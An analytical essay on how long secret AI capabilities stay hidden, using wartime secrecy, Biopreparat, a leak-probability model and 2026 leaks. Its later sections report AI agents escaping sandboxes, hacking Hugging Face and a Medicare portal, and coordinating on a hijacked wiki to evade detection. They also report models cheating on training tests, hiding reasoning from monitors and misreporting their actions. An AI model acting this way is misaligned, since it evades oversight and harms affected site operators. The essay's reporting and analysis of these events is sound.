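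In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without any outside trigger. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union he joined the air force but kept reading about uranium in his spare time, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. The Linda Hall Library says he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He concluded that the work had become a secret military project. Before writing to Stalin in April 1942, he got permission to give a seminar in Kazan on restarting Soviet research, which one physicist in the audience remembered as "very serious and well-grounded", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

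The letter's effect is doubtful. According to the Linda Hall Library, Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme in response. But Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American bombs, wrote in The New York Review of Books that it was unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Moscow already had better information. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in October 1941 a spy had delivered a British report on whether a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was approaching Moscow and the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a modest research project in September 1942, after news of German work had also reached him. He turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

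Flyorov was right, though, and he worked it out without a leak because he knew what should have been in the journals. An AI researcher might similarly notice that a lab had stopped publishing on a promising subject, or had bought far more computing power than its released models would require. AI companies already keep many methods private for commercial reasons, so their silence is harder to interpret. Specialists get this sort of warning first, including those who work for a rival.

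### Compartmentalisation and safety at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project limited its leaks partly through strict compartmentalisation, which had been the rule since June 1940, when the uranium work came under a government defence committee. Most workers never knew what they were making, so a careless remark gave away little. But compartmentalisation also kept safety information from people handling dangerous material.

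Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, told the best-known example in a lecture published as *Los Alamos from Below*. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were separating uranium-235. When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases neutrons, particles that can split other atoms. With enough uranium in one place, this becomes a chain reaction. The senior army officers knew roughly how much purified metal a bomb needed and that the plants would never hold that much at once, so they thought the plants were safe.

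Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited and saw workers moving large containers of uranium dissolved in water. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so a chain reaction can start in a solution with a small fraction of the uranium a bomb needs. The reaction could have killed people nearby with radiation, though it would not have flattened the plant. The workers could not have known this, because nobody had told them what the material was or how it behaved.

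Los Alamos calculated how much could safely be stored together and sent Feynman to explain. Oppenheimer had told him that if the army objected, he should say Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people at the plant knew how it worked. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman then taught the engineers about neutrons, and they redesigned the plant. He told this story some thirty years later and liked a good story, so he may have polished the details.

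A sealed AI lab could make the same kind of mistake. One team might know that a model has learned to hide its activity, while the team running the model's computers knows of a weak point in the network. If the rules stop them from talking, neither sees the danger. Kokotajlo's worry about a few dozen people checking a powerful system is more serious if each person can examine only part of it.

The Manhattan Project sometimes put speed ahead of secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, weighed the security risk of employing someone against what they could contribute. In July 1943 he ordered officials to clear Oppenheimer without delay, although an investigator suspected Oppenheimer still had Communist connections. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Groves later explained that finishing the bomb quickly mattered most. An AI lab in a race would be under the same pressure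 to accept some leaks for the sake of speed.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid a weapons programme for much longer. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. The next year it founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. The whole Soviet effort, including the army's own laboratories, employed about twice as many. Because Biopreparat also made real vaccines and antibiotics, staff and visitors had an innocent explanation for most of what they saw.

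The secret nearly came out in its sixth year, when anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk on 2 April 1979 and at least 66 people died. The authorities said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, removed hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid some of their notes and tissue samples.

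Reports of the deaths reached the West within months, and by early 1980 the US government suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory. But the official story was hard to disprove, because anthrax does infect livestock and people who eat them, and outsiders could not visit the city. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. After Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, Meselson took a team to investigate. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the release, and that animals had died farther along the same line. They published this evidence in 1994, fifteen years after the accident.

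*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggested that people would be more likely to believe a report of actual harm than a claim about what an AI can do. Sverdlovsk shows that even dozens of deaths may not convince people if the organisation responsible has a plausible alternative explanation and controls the evidence.

The decisive disclosure came from an insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989. He told British intelligence that the programme was about ten times as large as Western governments had thought. British and American leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their inspectors visited four sites in January 1991, but the two governments told the public very little. Outsiders had to wait about three more years for a clear account. The programme employed tens of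 thousands of people and ran for about 16 years before a senior insider gave foreign governments a warning they could use, and the Soviet Union was still running it two years later.

### A discovery at GCHQ

GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and protects the government's own, had a much smaller secret. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, showed that this was unnecessary in principle, because a receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key private for unlocking them. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it using two large prime numbers. Multiplying them is easy, but recovering them from their product is extremely hard, so the receiver can publish the product and keep the primes secret.

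GCHQ revealed these discoveries in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. The number of people who knew is uncertain, but it was probably dozens rather than thousands. Whitfield Diffie, an American cryptographer, heard a rumour and went to see Ellis in 1982, but learned little more than a hint.

GCHQ kept the secret for 27 years, but outsiders had the technology much sooner. Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, public-key cryptography, in 1976. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently worked out and published essentially the same method as Cocks. The idea therefore became public about six years after GCHQ had it, and the practical version about four years after. For the next twenty years GCHQ was hiding only the fact that it had discovered them first.

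Rediscovery may be quicker in AI, where several companies work on the same problems with similar tools. But it warns the public only if the second discoverer publishes it. Diffie and Hellman were academics who wanted everyone to know, whereas a second AI company might have the same reasons for silence as the first.

### The arithmetic of disclosure

The expected number of disclosures is the number of people who know (N), multiplied by each person's yearly chance of exposing the secret (p) and by the time in years (t). If people decide independently of one another, the chance that at least one disclosure has happened is:

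1 − e^(−pNt)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. This example uses an illustrative value of 0.001 for p, meaning that one person in a thousand gives the secret away each year.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in three months | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 53% | 95% |
| 30 | 0.75% | 3% |

With 3,000 people, the company should expect the news to come out within a year, with a slightly better than even chance that it comes out within three months. With 30 people, the company can be fairly confident that nothing will come out.

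The Manhattan Project had around 1,500 recorded leaks in about two years among some 125,000 workers, or roughly 0.6% per person per year, but none of them exposed the bomb to the public. This is consistent with the formula because p measures how often people talk to someone who understands what they hear, believes it and can spread it. If p included every leak, it would be six times the value in the table, and the formula would predict exposure within days for a workforce that large. The record suggests that fewer than about one leak in 500 would have exposed the bomb under the conditions of the time, which included press censorship and a popular war. An AI company has neither, and a careless remark from an AI researcher is much more likely to reach a reporter who understands it and is free to publish.

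### Estimating p from real scandals

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, all from large American institutions. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated so that doctors could observe the disease. In the 1990s Frederic Whitehurst exposed misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory.

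For each case, he assumed that the secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. He then solved for p using the number of people and the number of years. The last row of this table applies his calculation to Biopreparat, counting from its foundation to Pasechnik's defection.

| Secret | People counted | Years | Estimate of p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
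| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |
| Biopreparat | 30,000 | 16 | 1.5 |

All of these estimates are far below the illustrative 0.001, or 1,000 per million, but they depend heavily on who is counted. The 30,000 people for PRISM are the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom probably did not know about it. The Tuskegee figure is the number of officers in the whole Public Health Service in recent times. Grimes chose such large groups deliberately, to make people look as good at keeping secrets as he plausibly could. In the FBI case, only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons. Counting only them would raise p to about 4,400 per million, while counting from the laboratory's foundation in 1932 would lower his original figure to about 21. These two defensible readings of the same scandal differ by a factor of about 200.

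The published model also had a mathematical error. Three days after the paper appeared, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in a comment on the journal's website that some of its curves fell over time, which implied that a secret could become less likely to have already come out. The model used a formula for a constant group of people even when the group was shrinking, for instance because its members were dying. In March 2016, Grimes published a correction that replaced the constant rate with one that adds up the risk over time as the group changes, and his main results stood.

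The corrected formula has another weakness. It caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so 3,000 people and a p of 0.001 give a 61% chance of exposure within a year, where the simpler formula gives 95%. The cap also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. In 2016 he used his lowest estimate of p to calculate that 714,000 drug-company employees would take 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposing a hidden cancer cure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same estimate but counted in weeks, and on that version the same employees would take about 56 weeks. The choice of formula makes little difference for a lab of a few thousand people at his low estimates of p.

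Critics have also attacked the data. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that a sample of exposed secrets cannot show how often secrets come out, because nobody can count the ones that never did. Omitting those secrets makes the estimate of p too high, while counting whole institutions makes it too low, and no one knows which error is larger. He also thought the three cases had too little in common to support a general figure. The Tuskegee doctors had published their findings in medical journals for years, so outsiders could have objected much earlier. A reader in the same online discussion as nmrqip argued that nobody could extrapolate from three numbers when one was more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

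People also don't leak independently, because colleagues share an employer, a mood and a sense of what is acceptable. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a silent culture, with p at zero, or a talkative one, with p at 0.002. The average p is still 0.001, but the chance that 3,000 people expose a secret within a year drops from 95% to 50%, because nobody in the silent company leaks, however many people know. The effect can also go the other way, if one person's disclosure encourages others. Grimes acknowledged that his model left out such interactions.

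The estimates are too weak to predict when a particular AI lab would leak. The conclusion that secrets last longer when fewer people know them is more reliable. Even Grimes, who wanted to show that big conspiracies fail, thought that those that last probably do so because few people know about them, not because those people are unusually discreet.

### When few humans need to know

Until recently, an AI lab could not reduce the number of people who knew about its best work without slowing that work down, but it could if AI systems did most of the research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a scenario in which a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. The company could move its other researchers, particularly junior ones, to projects unrelated to the secret work, avoiding a sudden wave of departures that might reveal it. Or it could dismiss them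 and say it wanted a smaller, more talented team.

The essay compares AI workers to researchers on a secret military project in North Korea. The researchers cannot leave the site for years. Interrogators question them with lie detectors, guards listen to their conversations, and managers may feed them false news about the rest of the project. Such measures are expensive and make people work badly. They would cost little with AI workers, because a company can record everything an AI system reads and writes, erase its memory and question it as often as it likes. The company could also use AI to monitor its remaining employees' computers and identify potential whistleblowers, then keep those people away from the secret.

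AI assistants could make compartmentalisation less of a burden. The essay suggests that an assistant might have more information than the employee it helps and share only what the task requires. Such an assistant could have warned the workers at Oak Ridge about water without telling them about the bomb. But the lab's safety would then depend on an AI system's judgement, and the people it advised could not know what it had left out.

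One part of the essay's comparison, the assumption that AI systems cannot leave their workplace, already looks weaker than it did in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before anyone had told the public that the prototype existed. Even if AI workers don't gossip, outsiders can detect some of what they do.

If they stay inside, the company is much more likely to keep the secret. Going from 3,000 people to 30 cuts the chance of exposure within three months from 53% to 0.75%, if each person's annual chance of giving the secret away (p) stays at 0.001. For the chance of exposure to return to 50%, p would have to rise to about 9%. The 30 might be more likely to speak than ordinary employees, because they would see the most alarming evidence. But the company would have chosen them for loyalty, and many would have a lot of money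 at stake.

One objection to the idea that a lab could hide work on this scale is that everyone can see the data centres. The essay answers that a company would build most of them beforehand, and that a building full of chips looks much the same whether the chips are used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. An outsider would have to estimate how much computing power the public products need and notice that the company had far more than that. Similarly, the government moved about 1,200 residents to make room for the Manhattan Project's Hanford site, so many people knew that something large was going on there, but not what it was.

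Fundraising is a more serious obstacle. The essay's rough estimate of the cost of an intelligence explosion is $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have paid for projects of that size before. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money, a gas project in Australia cost $54 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A company might also fund the secret work by selling its weaker models, or by offering limited access to industries such as finance that would pay a great deal. But investors usually want to see what they are buying, and each person who sees it could talk. A company that still depends on outside money would probably find it hard to keep the number of people who know near 30.

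Some people also argue that governments would have less reason to insist on secrecy because foreign intelligence agencies would find out anyway. That might weaken the motive for secrecy, but the wartime history suggests it would not remove it. American officials expected rival governments to learn of the bomb project eventually, but kept hiding it from Congress and the public. A foreign agency that discovers a dangerous capability also has little reason to warn anyone else.

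A lab would have to keep its secret for much less time than Biopreparat did. The philosopher David Coady, whom Hagen discusses, points out that a conspiracy can succeed if it stays secret until its work is done, even if it is exposed later. An intelligence explosion might take only a few months. If 30 people knew about one, and each had a 1% chance per year of exposing it, the chance that the public would hear about it within six months would be about 14%. That 1% is 40 times the highest estimate in Grimes.

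## What leaks from AI companies have revealed, and how early

Since 2023 the public has learned about several unreleased AI models through leaks. These cases are a better guide to frontier labs than wartime secrets are, because AI staff face much lighter penalties for talking. In this table, "lead" means the time between the leak and the company's own public account.

| Date | What came out | Route | Lead | Was it right? | What followed |
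|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI had a promising system called Q* | Press leak | About ten months | Yes about the research, doubtful about the danger | Speculation |
| 26 March 2026 | Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills | Accidental exposure | 12 days | Yes | Anthropic closed the files and confirmed the model |
| 4 September 2026 | OpenAI had known for weeks that its agents had taken over a German wiki | Press leak, alongside outside research | At most three days | Yes about the agents; OpenAI disputes other claims | Members of the European Parliament called for action |
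| 26 September 2026 | Companies and researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents | Press leak | 13 days before Anthropic described some of its own | Total unconfirmed | More disclosures |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Press report, partly on the record | Hours at most | Yes | OpenAI had already acted |
| 24 November 2026 | Staff feared that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI could not be released safely | Press leak | No full official account yet | Partly confirmed | Both companies replied |

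### Q* and o1

In November 2023, in the week that OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, Reuters reported that some of the company's researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The discovery involved a system called Q*, which could solve maths problems at about the level of a schoolchild. The Verge then reported that the board had never received such a letter.

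In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Shlegeris describes o1 as much better than previous models in some areas. He treats Q* as an early form of o1 and counts ten months of secrecy.

This leak came earlier than any other in the table, but it gave people very little they could use. Outsiders knew that the system could do harmless-sounding school mathematics and that some researchers thought it was dangerous, which seemed exaggerated. The important fact was that OpenAI could train a model by trial and error to reason better in writing. Shlegeris thinks this has mattered a great deal for both capabilities and safety. He had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it.

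That fact was information about a method. If it had leaked in 2023, safety researchers could have started studying written reasoning months sooner, but competitors could also have started copying it.

### Claude Mythos

The public learned about Anthropic's Mythos model from files the company had accidentally exposed, not from an employee. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the system storing the company's website content made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. It held close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the model. *Fortune* told Anthropic about the exposure on 26 March 2026. The company closed the store to the public, blamed human error and confirmed that it was developing a new model.

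Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reports that in the draft Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic planned to give defenders access first. Two security researchers, one at a security company and one at the University of Cambridge, had found the material separately, so others may have found it too.

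The draft's warning was accurate. In June a US official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

Anthropic's staff had been using the model since 24 February, so the exposure cut the delay before the public learned of it from 42 days to 30. This gave defenders 12 more days of warning, but most of them had neither the model nor a list of flaws to repair. They had more time before ordinary customers could use the model. Mallett (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts New "Safe" Mythos AI Model*, reported a restricted public launch on 10 June, about eleven weeks after the exposure.

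An accidental leak like this can reveal only what someone has written down and stored where outsiders can reach it. The files included a draft announcement because Anthropic was preparing to announce the model, and a lab that wanted to hide a capability would not write one.

Companies also warn of dangerous capabilities without a leak. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in OpenAI's safety policy (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra 27 days later and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

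### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who had given the newspaper an interview. The report was therefore partly an official disclosure, whoever first alerted the reporter. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says OpenAI confirmed the decision to other outlets the same day.

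Jain said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking the user, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Another lab could use those details to test its own models for the same faults.

OpenAI had already stopped the release, so the public didn't need to do anything about it. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have explained the decision without the *Journal*'s story. A company can cancel an unannounced model without anyone outside noticing.

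### The Axios report of November 2026

The widest leak so far came on 24 November 2026 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some staff wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

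The sources gave two main reasons. First, companies reward models in training for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Second, researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

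OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that the models existed or that staff were worried.

Much of this was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so people knew the company had a stronger model than the ones it was selling. Senior staff had also given warnings under their own names. In September, according to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned that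 week and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

According to the leak, many less prominent employees agreed, and their fears concerned models the company already had. The leak contained no test results and no evidence that any specific model was out of control. A regulator who read it would know which questions to ask but would have no specific danger to address.

The number of sources suggests that AI workers talk far more readily than the people in Grimes's three scandals. If the two companies had 20,000 employees between them and only 12 of the sources worked there, that would be 600 people per million for a single article, more than twice his highest estimate for a whole year. But these people were describing a worry that many colleagues shared, and fewer might be willing to reveal a specific technical secret.

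### Dangers that came out another way

The first public news of the most serious known incidents of 2026 came from victims, outside researchers and the companies' own searches, not from leaks.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the public heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days |
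| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From May | Outside researchers | 4 September | More than three months |
| OpenAI agents leave messages on more than ten other sites | About May to July | Six sets of outside investigators | 9 September | Up to about four months |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in mid-August | Late September | About 14 weeks |
| Claude models break into outside systems during tests | From January | Anthropic | 30 July to 9 September | About seven months for the oldest |

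Hugging Face detected its intruder with the help of an AI system that looked for suspicious activity, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

On 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, its security staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them, which is how the two companies realised they were investigating the same event.

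There were signs inside OpenAI before the alert in June. On 8 May an agent that could not open files it needed for its task tried to break through the software that kept it off the internet. It failed, but four days later another agent used the same software to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, about when an internal team noticed the message board, agents were using one another's notes to get online. No reporter published anything about this in the seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement.

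One likely reason is that few people knew. OpenAI says that only a few of its staff used the prototype responsible for most of the intrusion. If 50 people had understood what the agents were doing, and each had a 1% chance per year of exposing it, the chance of a leak between 26 May and 16 July would have been about 7%. Even fewer people may have understood it, since the managers who dealt with the July outage did not grasp what the notes meant.

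Leaks did help correct the story afterwards. By 28 July, sources had told Reuters that OpenAI failed to notice the hack for a week, in a story carried by iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026). An official review by METR and Redwood Research then found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, rather than the one or two previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the notes in May and an attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

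The German wiki shows how outside research and leaks can work together. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of runaway agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a small site for programmers. OpenAI's agents had turned it into a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

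The researchers could see what the agents had done but not what OpenAI knew. Two insiders told Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story.

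Other people then began to search for traces on other sites. Five days later, Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reported findings from six groups of investigators, many of whom had matched usernames or odd strings of text from the wiki with traces elsewhere. Their totals differed, but everyone Reuters spoke to had found more than ten sites, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008. Reuters could not check every site. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack.

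Some dangers leave no traces that the public can search. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, which no outsider could have done, and found four tests in which the models had reached the open internet. Official testers have found other cases. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its own cyber tests.

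In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents. Thirteen days later, Anthropic described some of its own in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government sites. Anthropic said the known cases had done very little harm. It presented the report as part of a plan to publish more often, so the leak may not have prompted it.

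### Could anyone act on the warnings?

A useful warning has to reach someone who can act, in time, and that person has to believe it and know enough to respond. The Mythos exposure came closest to meeting these conditions. Security staff everywhere heard about the model before most people could use it, and they had documents and the company's confirmation. But they did not learn which of their systems the model could break.

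The leads in the first table sometimes understate how much earlier a leak informed the public. When a company confirms something only because a reporter asked, the lead is a few hours, but the public might otherwise have waited months or never found out. The wiki report was therefore more valuable than its lead suggests, though it still came late for the people affected. The site's operator had already spent hours cleaning up, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

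People believed most of these leaks because the companies quickly confirmed the main facts, but the Q* leak had no such confirmation. A leak about a capability that a company was determined to deny would probably resemble the Q* leak more than the Mythos leak, unless the source brought documents.

Officials have responded mainly to known harm. After the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. OpenAI itself paused much of its model development for two weeks, as Seetharaman reported. According to Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, the wiki story led members of the European Parliament to urge the EU's AI Office to use its new powers and stop relying on companies to report on themselves. In each case the authorities had a specific event to ask about. The leaks about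 unreleased models drew statements from the companies but no comparable public action.

Official warnings can fail for the same reasons as leaks. In June an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got past repeated blocks and into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database. The agent is not known to have accessed personal medical information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which collects accounts from the *Guardian* and other outlets, reports that OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August but did not email the agency until 10 September, 84 days after the event. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency told Australia's cyber intelligence service five days later and took another week to ask OpenAI for details. The public learned of the intrusion when the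 government revealed it, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

The record has the same bias that Hagen criticised in Grimes's data. A capability that a lab has successfully hidden appears in neither table, so leaks look more reliable than they are. The record also omits gossip and confidential reports to regulators, some of which may have done unrecorded good. Several of the 2026 incidents were found only because people looked for them. Andrew Yoon, who found 18 of the extra websites, thought it almost certain that there was more to discover.

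For these reasons the tables cannot show what share of dangers leak, but they do show that important events at a leading lab can go unreported for weeks or months even when some employees have noticed them. They also suggest that insiders are better at exposing what a company has left out of a story than at breaking it.

### How far behind the public is

In May 2026, Shlegeris guessed that insiders had a head start of 2.5 months. Kokotajlo had guessed three to nine months in 2025, but the two were estimating different things.

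Shlegeris asked how much a job inside a lab would help his safety research, and considered three kinds of knowledge. He thought insiders had their largest advantage in knowledge of safety work, such as how companies train a model's character and which problems come up when they do. Insiders also know how their managers react to evidence of danger. He ranked knowledge of unreleased models' capabilities second. Knowledge of new technical methods came last, because most of what researchers know about the risk of misaligned AI does not depend on them.

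Even insiders know much less about other AI companies than about their own, and compartmentalisation hides some of their own company's work from them. ChatGPT's reception in 2022 seems to have surprised the people who built it. Shlegeris guessed that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from a well-connected outsider's to that of the company's chief executive.

His 2.5-month figure is therefore an estimate of how useful inside knowledge is to one well-informed researcher, whereas Kokotajlo was estimating how long a capability stays hidden.

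The known cases fall on both sides of Kokotajlo's range. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Q* preceded o1 by at least ten months. The gap for Mythos was only 42 days, though some of its capabilities must have existed before staff had access. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI probably can no longer keep a leading model to itself for seven months because its competitors are so close.

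He expects longer delays and less gossip if one company's AI systems speed up its research enough to put it far ahead. Outsiders would then learn less and less from its public products about what it had internally. Each month of delay would also matter more, because a researcher two months behind could be working on problems that no longer existed. The company might make irreversible decisions before the public could comment.

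The Axios report is an early test of that prediction. Mills's sources described rapid advances in AI research and a wide gap between internal and public models, the conditions Shlegeris was worried about. People were still talking, but mostly about their fears, and they gave few details of what the models could do. The public may therefore have been hearing more while learning little about capabilities.

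### Whether the labs have become tighter

Kokotajlo predicted in 2025 that companies would divide their staff into more closed groups, and OpenAI had already begun to do so. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", limiting which employees could see sensitive methods and new products. The small group that used the Hugging Face prototype fits this pattern, although OpenAI does not say in its report whether it restricted the group for secrecy or because few people needed the model.

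OpenAI tightened security after the attack. In late July 2026 it moved the weights of the prototype and related models into restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had been using. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. These measures make it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to escape, but they do much less to stop an employee from describing a model to a friend.

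OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October for allegedly sharing too much and mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers. The dismissals could make other employees more careful, particularly about talking to outside safety groups.

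The evidence that labs remain leaky is at least as strong. Anthropic exposed its plans for Mythos and, within a week, the source code of its coding tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Reuters found insiders willing to discuss the wiki incident while OpenAI was still keeping it quiet. Less than two months after the dismissals, more than two dozen people spoke to Axios.

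## Whether insiders speak up, and what happens when they do

Many AI employees talked to reporters in 2026. It is much harder to tell how many others saw something alarming and kept quiet, or told a manager who ignored them. Whistleblowing has a longer record in other industries, where the best figures concern fraud.

### How fraud comes to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about cases they have worked on. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds.

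The tips usually came late. The typical fraud had run for 12 months before detection, and the frauds that tips exposed had run just as long. Those caught by automated transaction monitoring had run for about 7 months. Frauds by owners or executives typically lasted 23 months, compared with 8 for those by ordinary employees. At an AI lab, the people who decided to keep a capability secret would probably be executives too.

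Organisations with a formal way to report wrongdoing typically found frauds after 11 months, and those without one after 17 months, although the first group may also have been better run in other ways. The public seldom heard about the frauds. Once a fraud had come to light, somebody told law enforcement in 27% of cases and the media in 1%.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles on each fraud to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, 7%.

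They counted only whoever set off each scandal. For the energy company Enron, that was the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee most people call the Enron whistleblower. They also acknowledged that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts, in which case 17% is too low.

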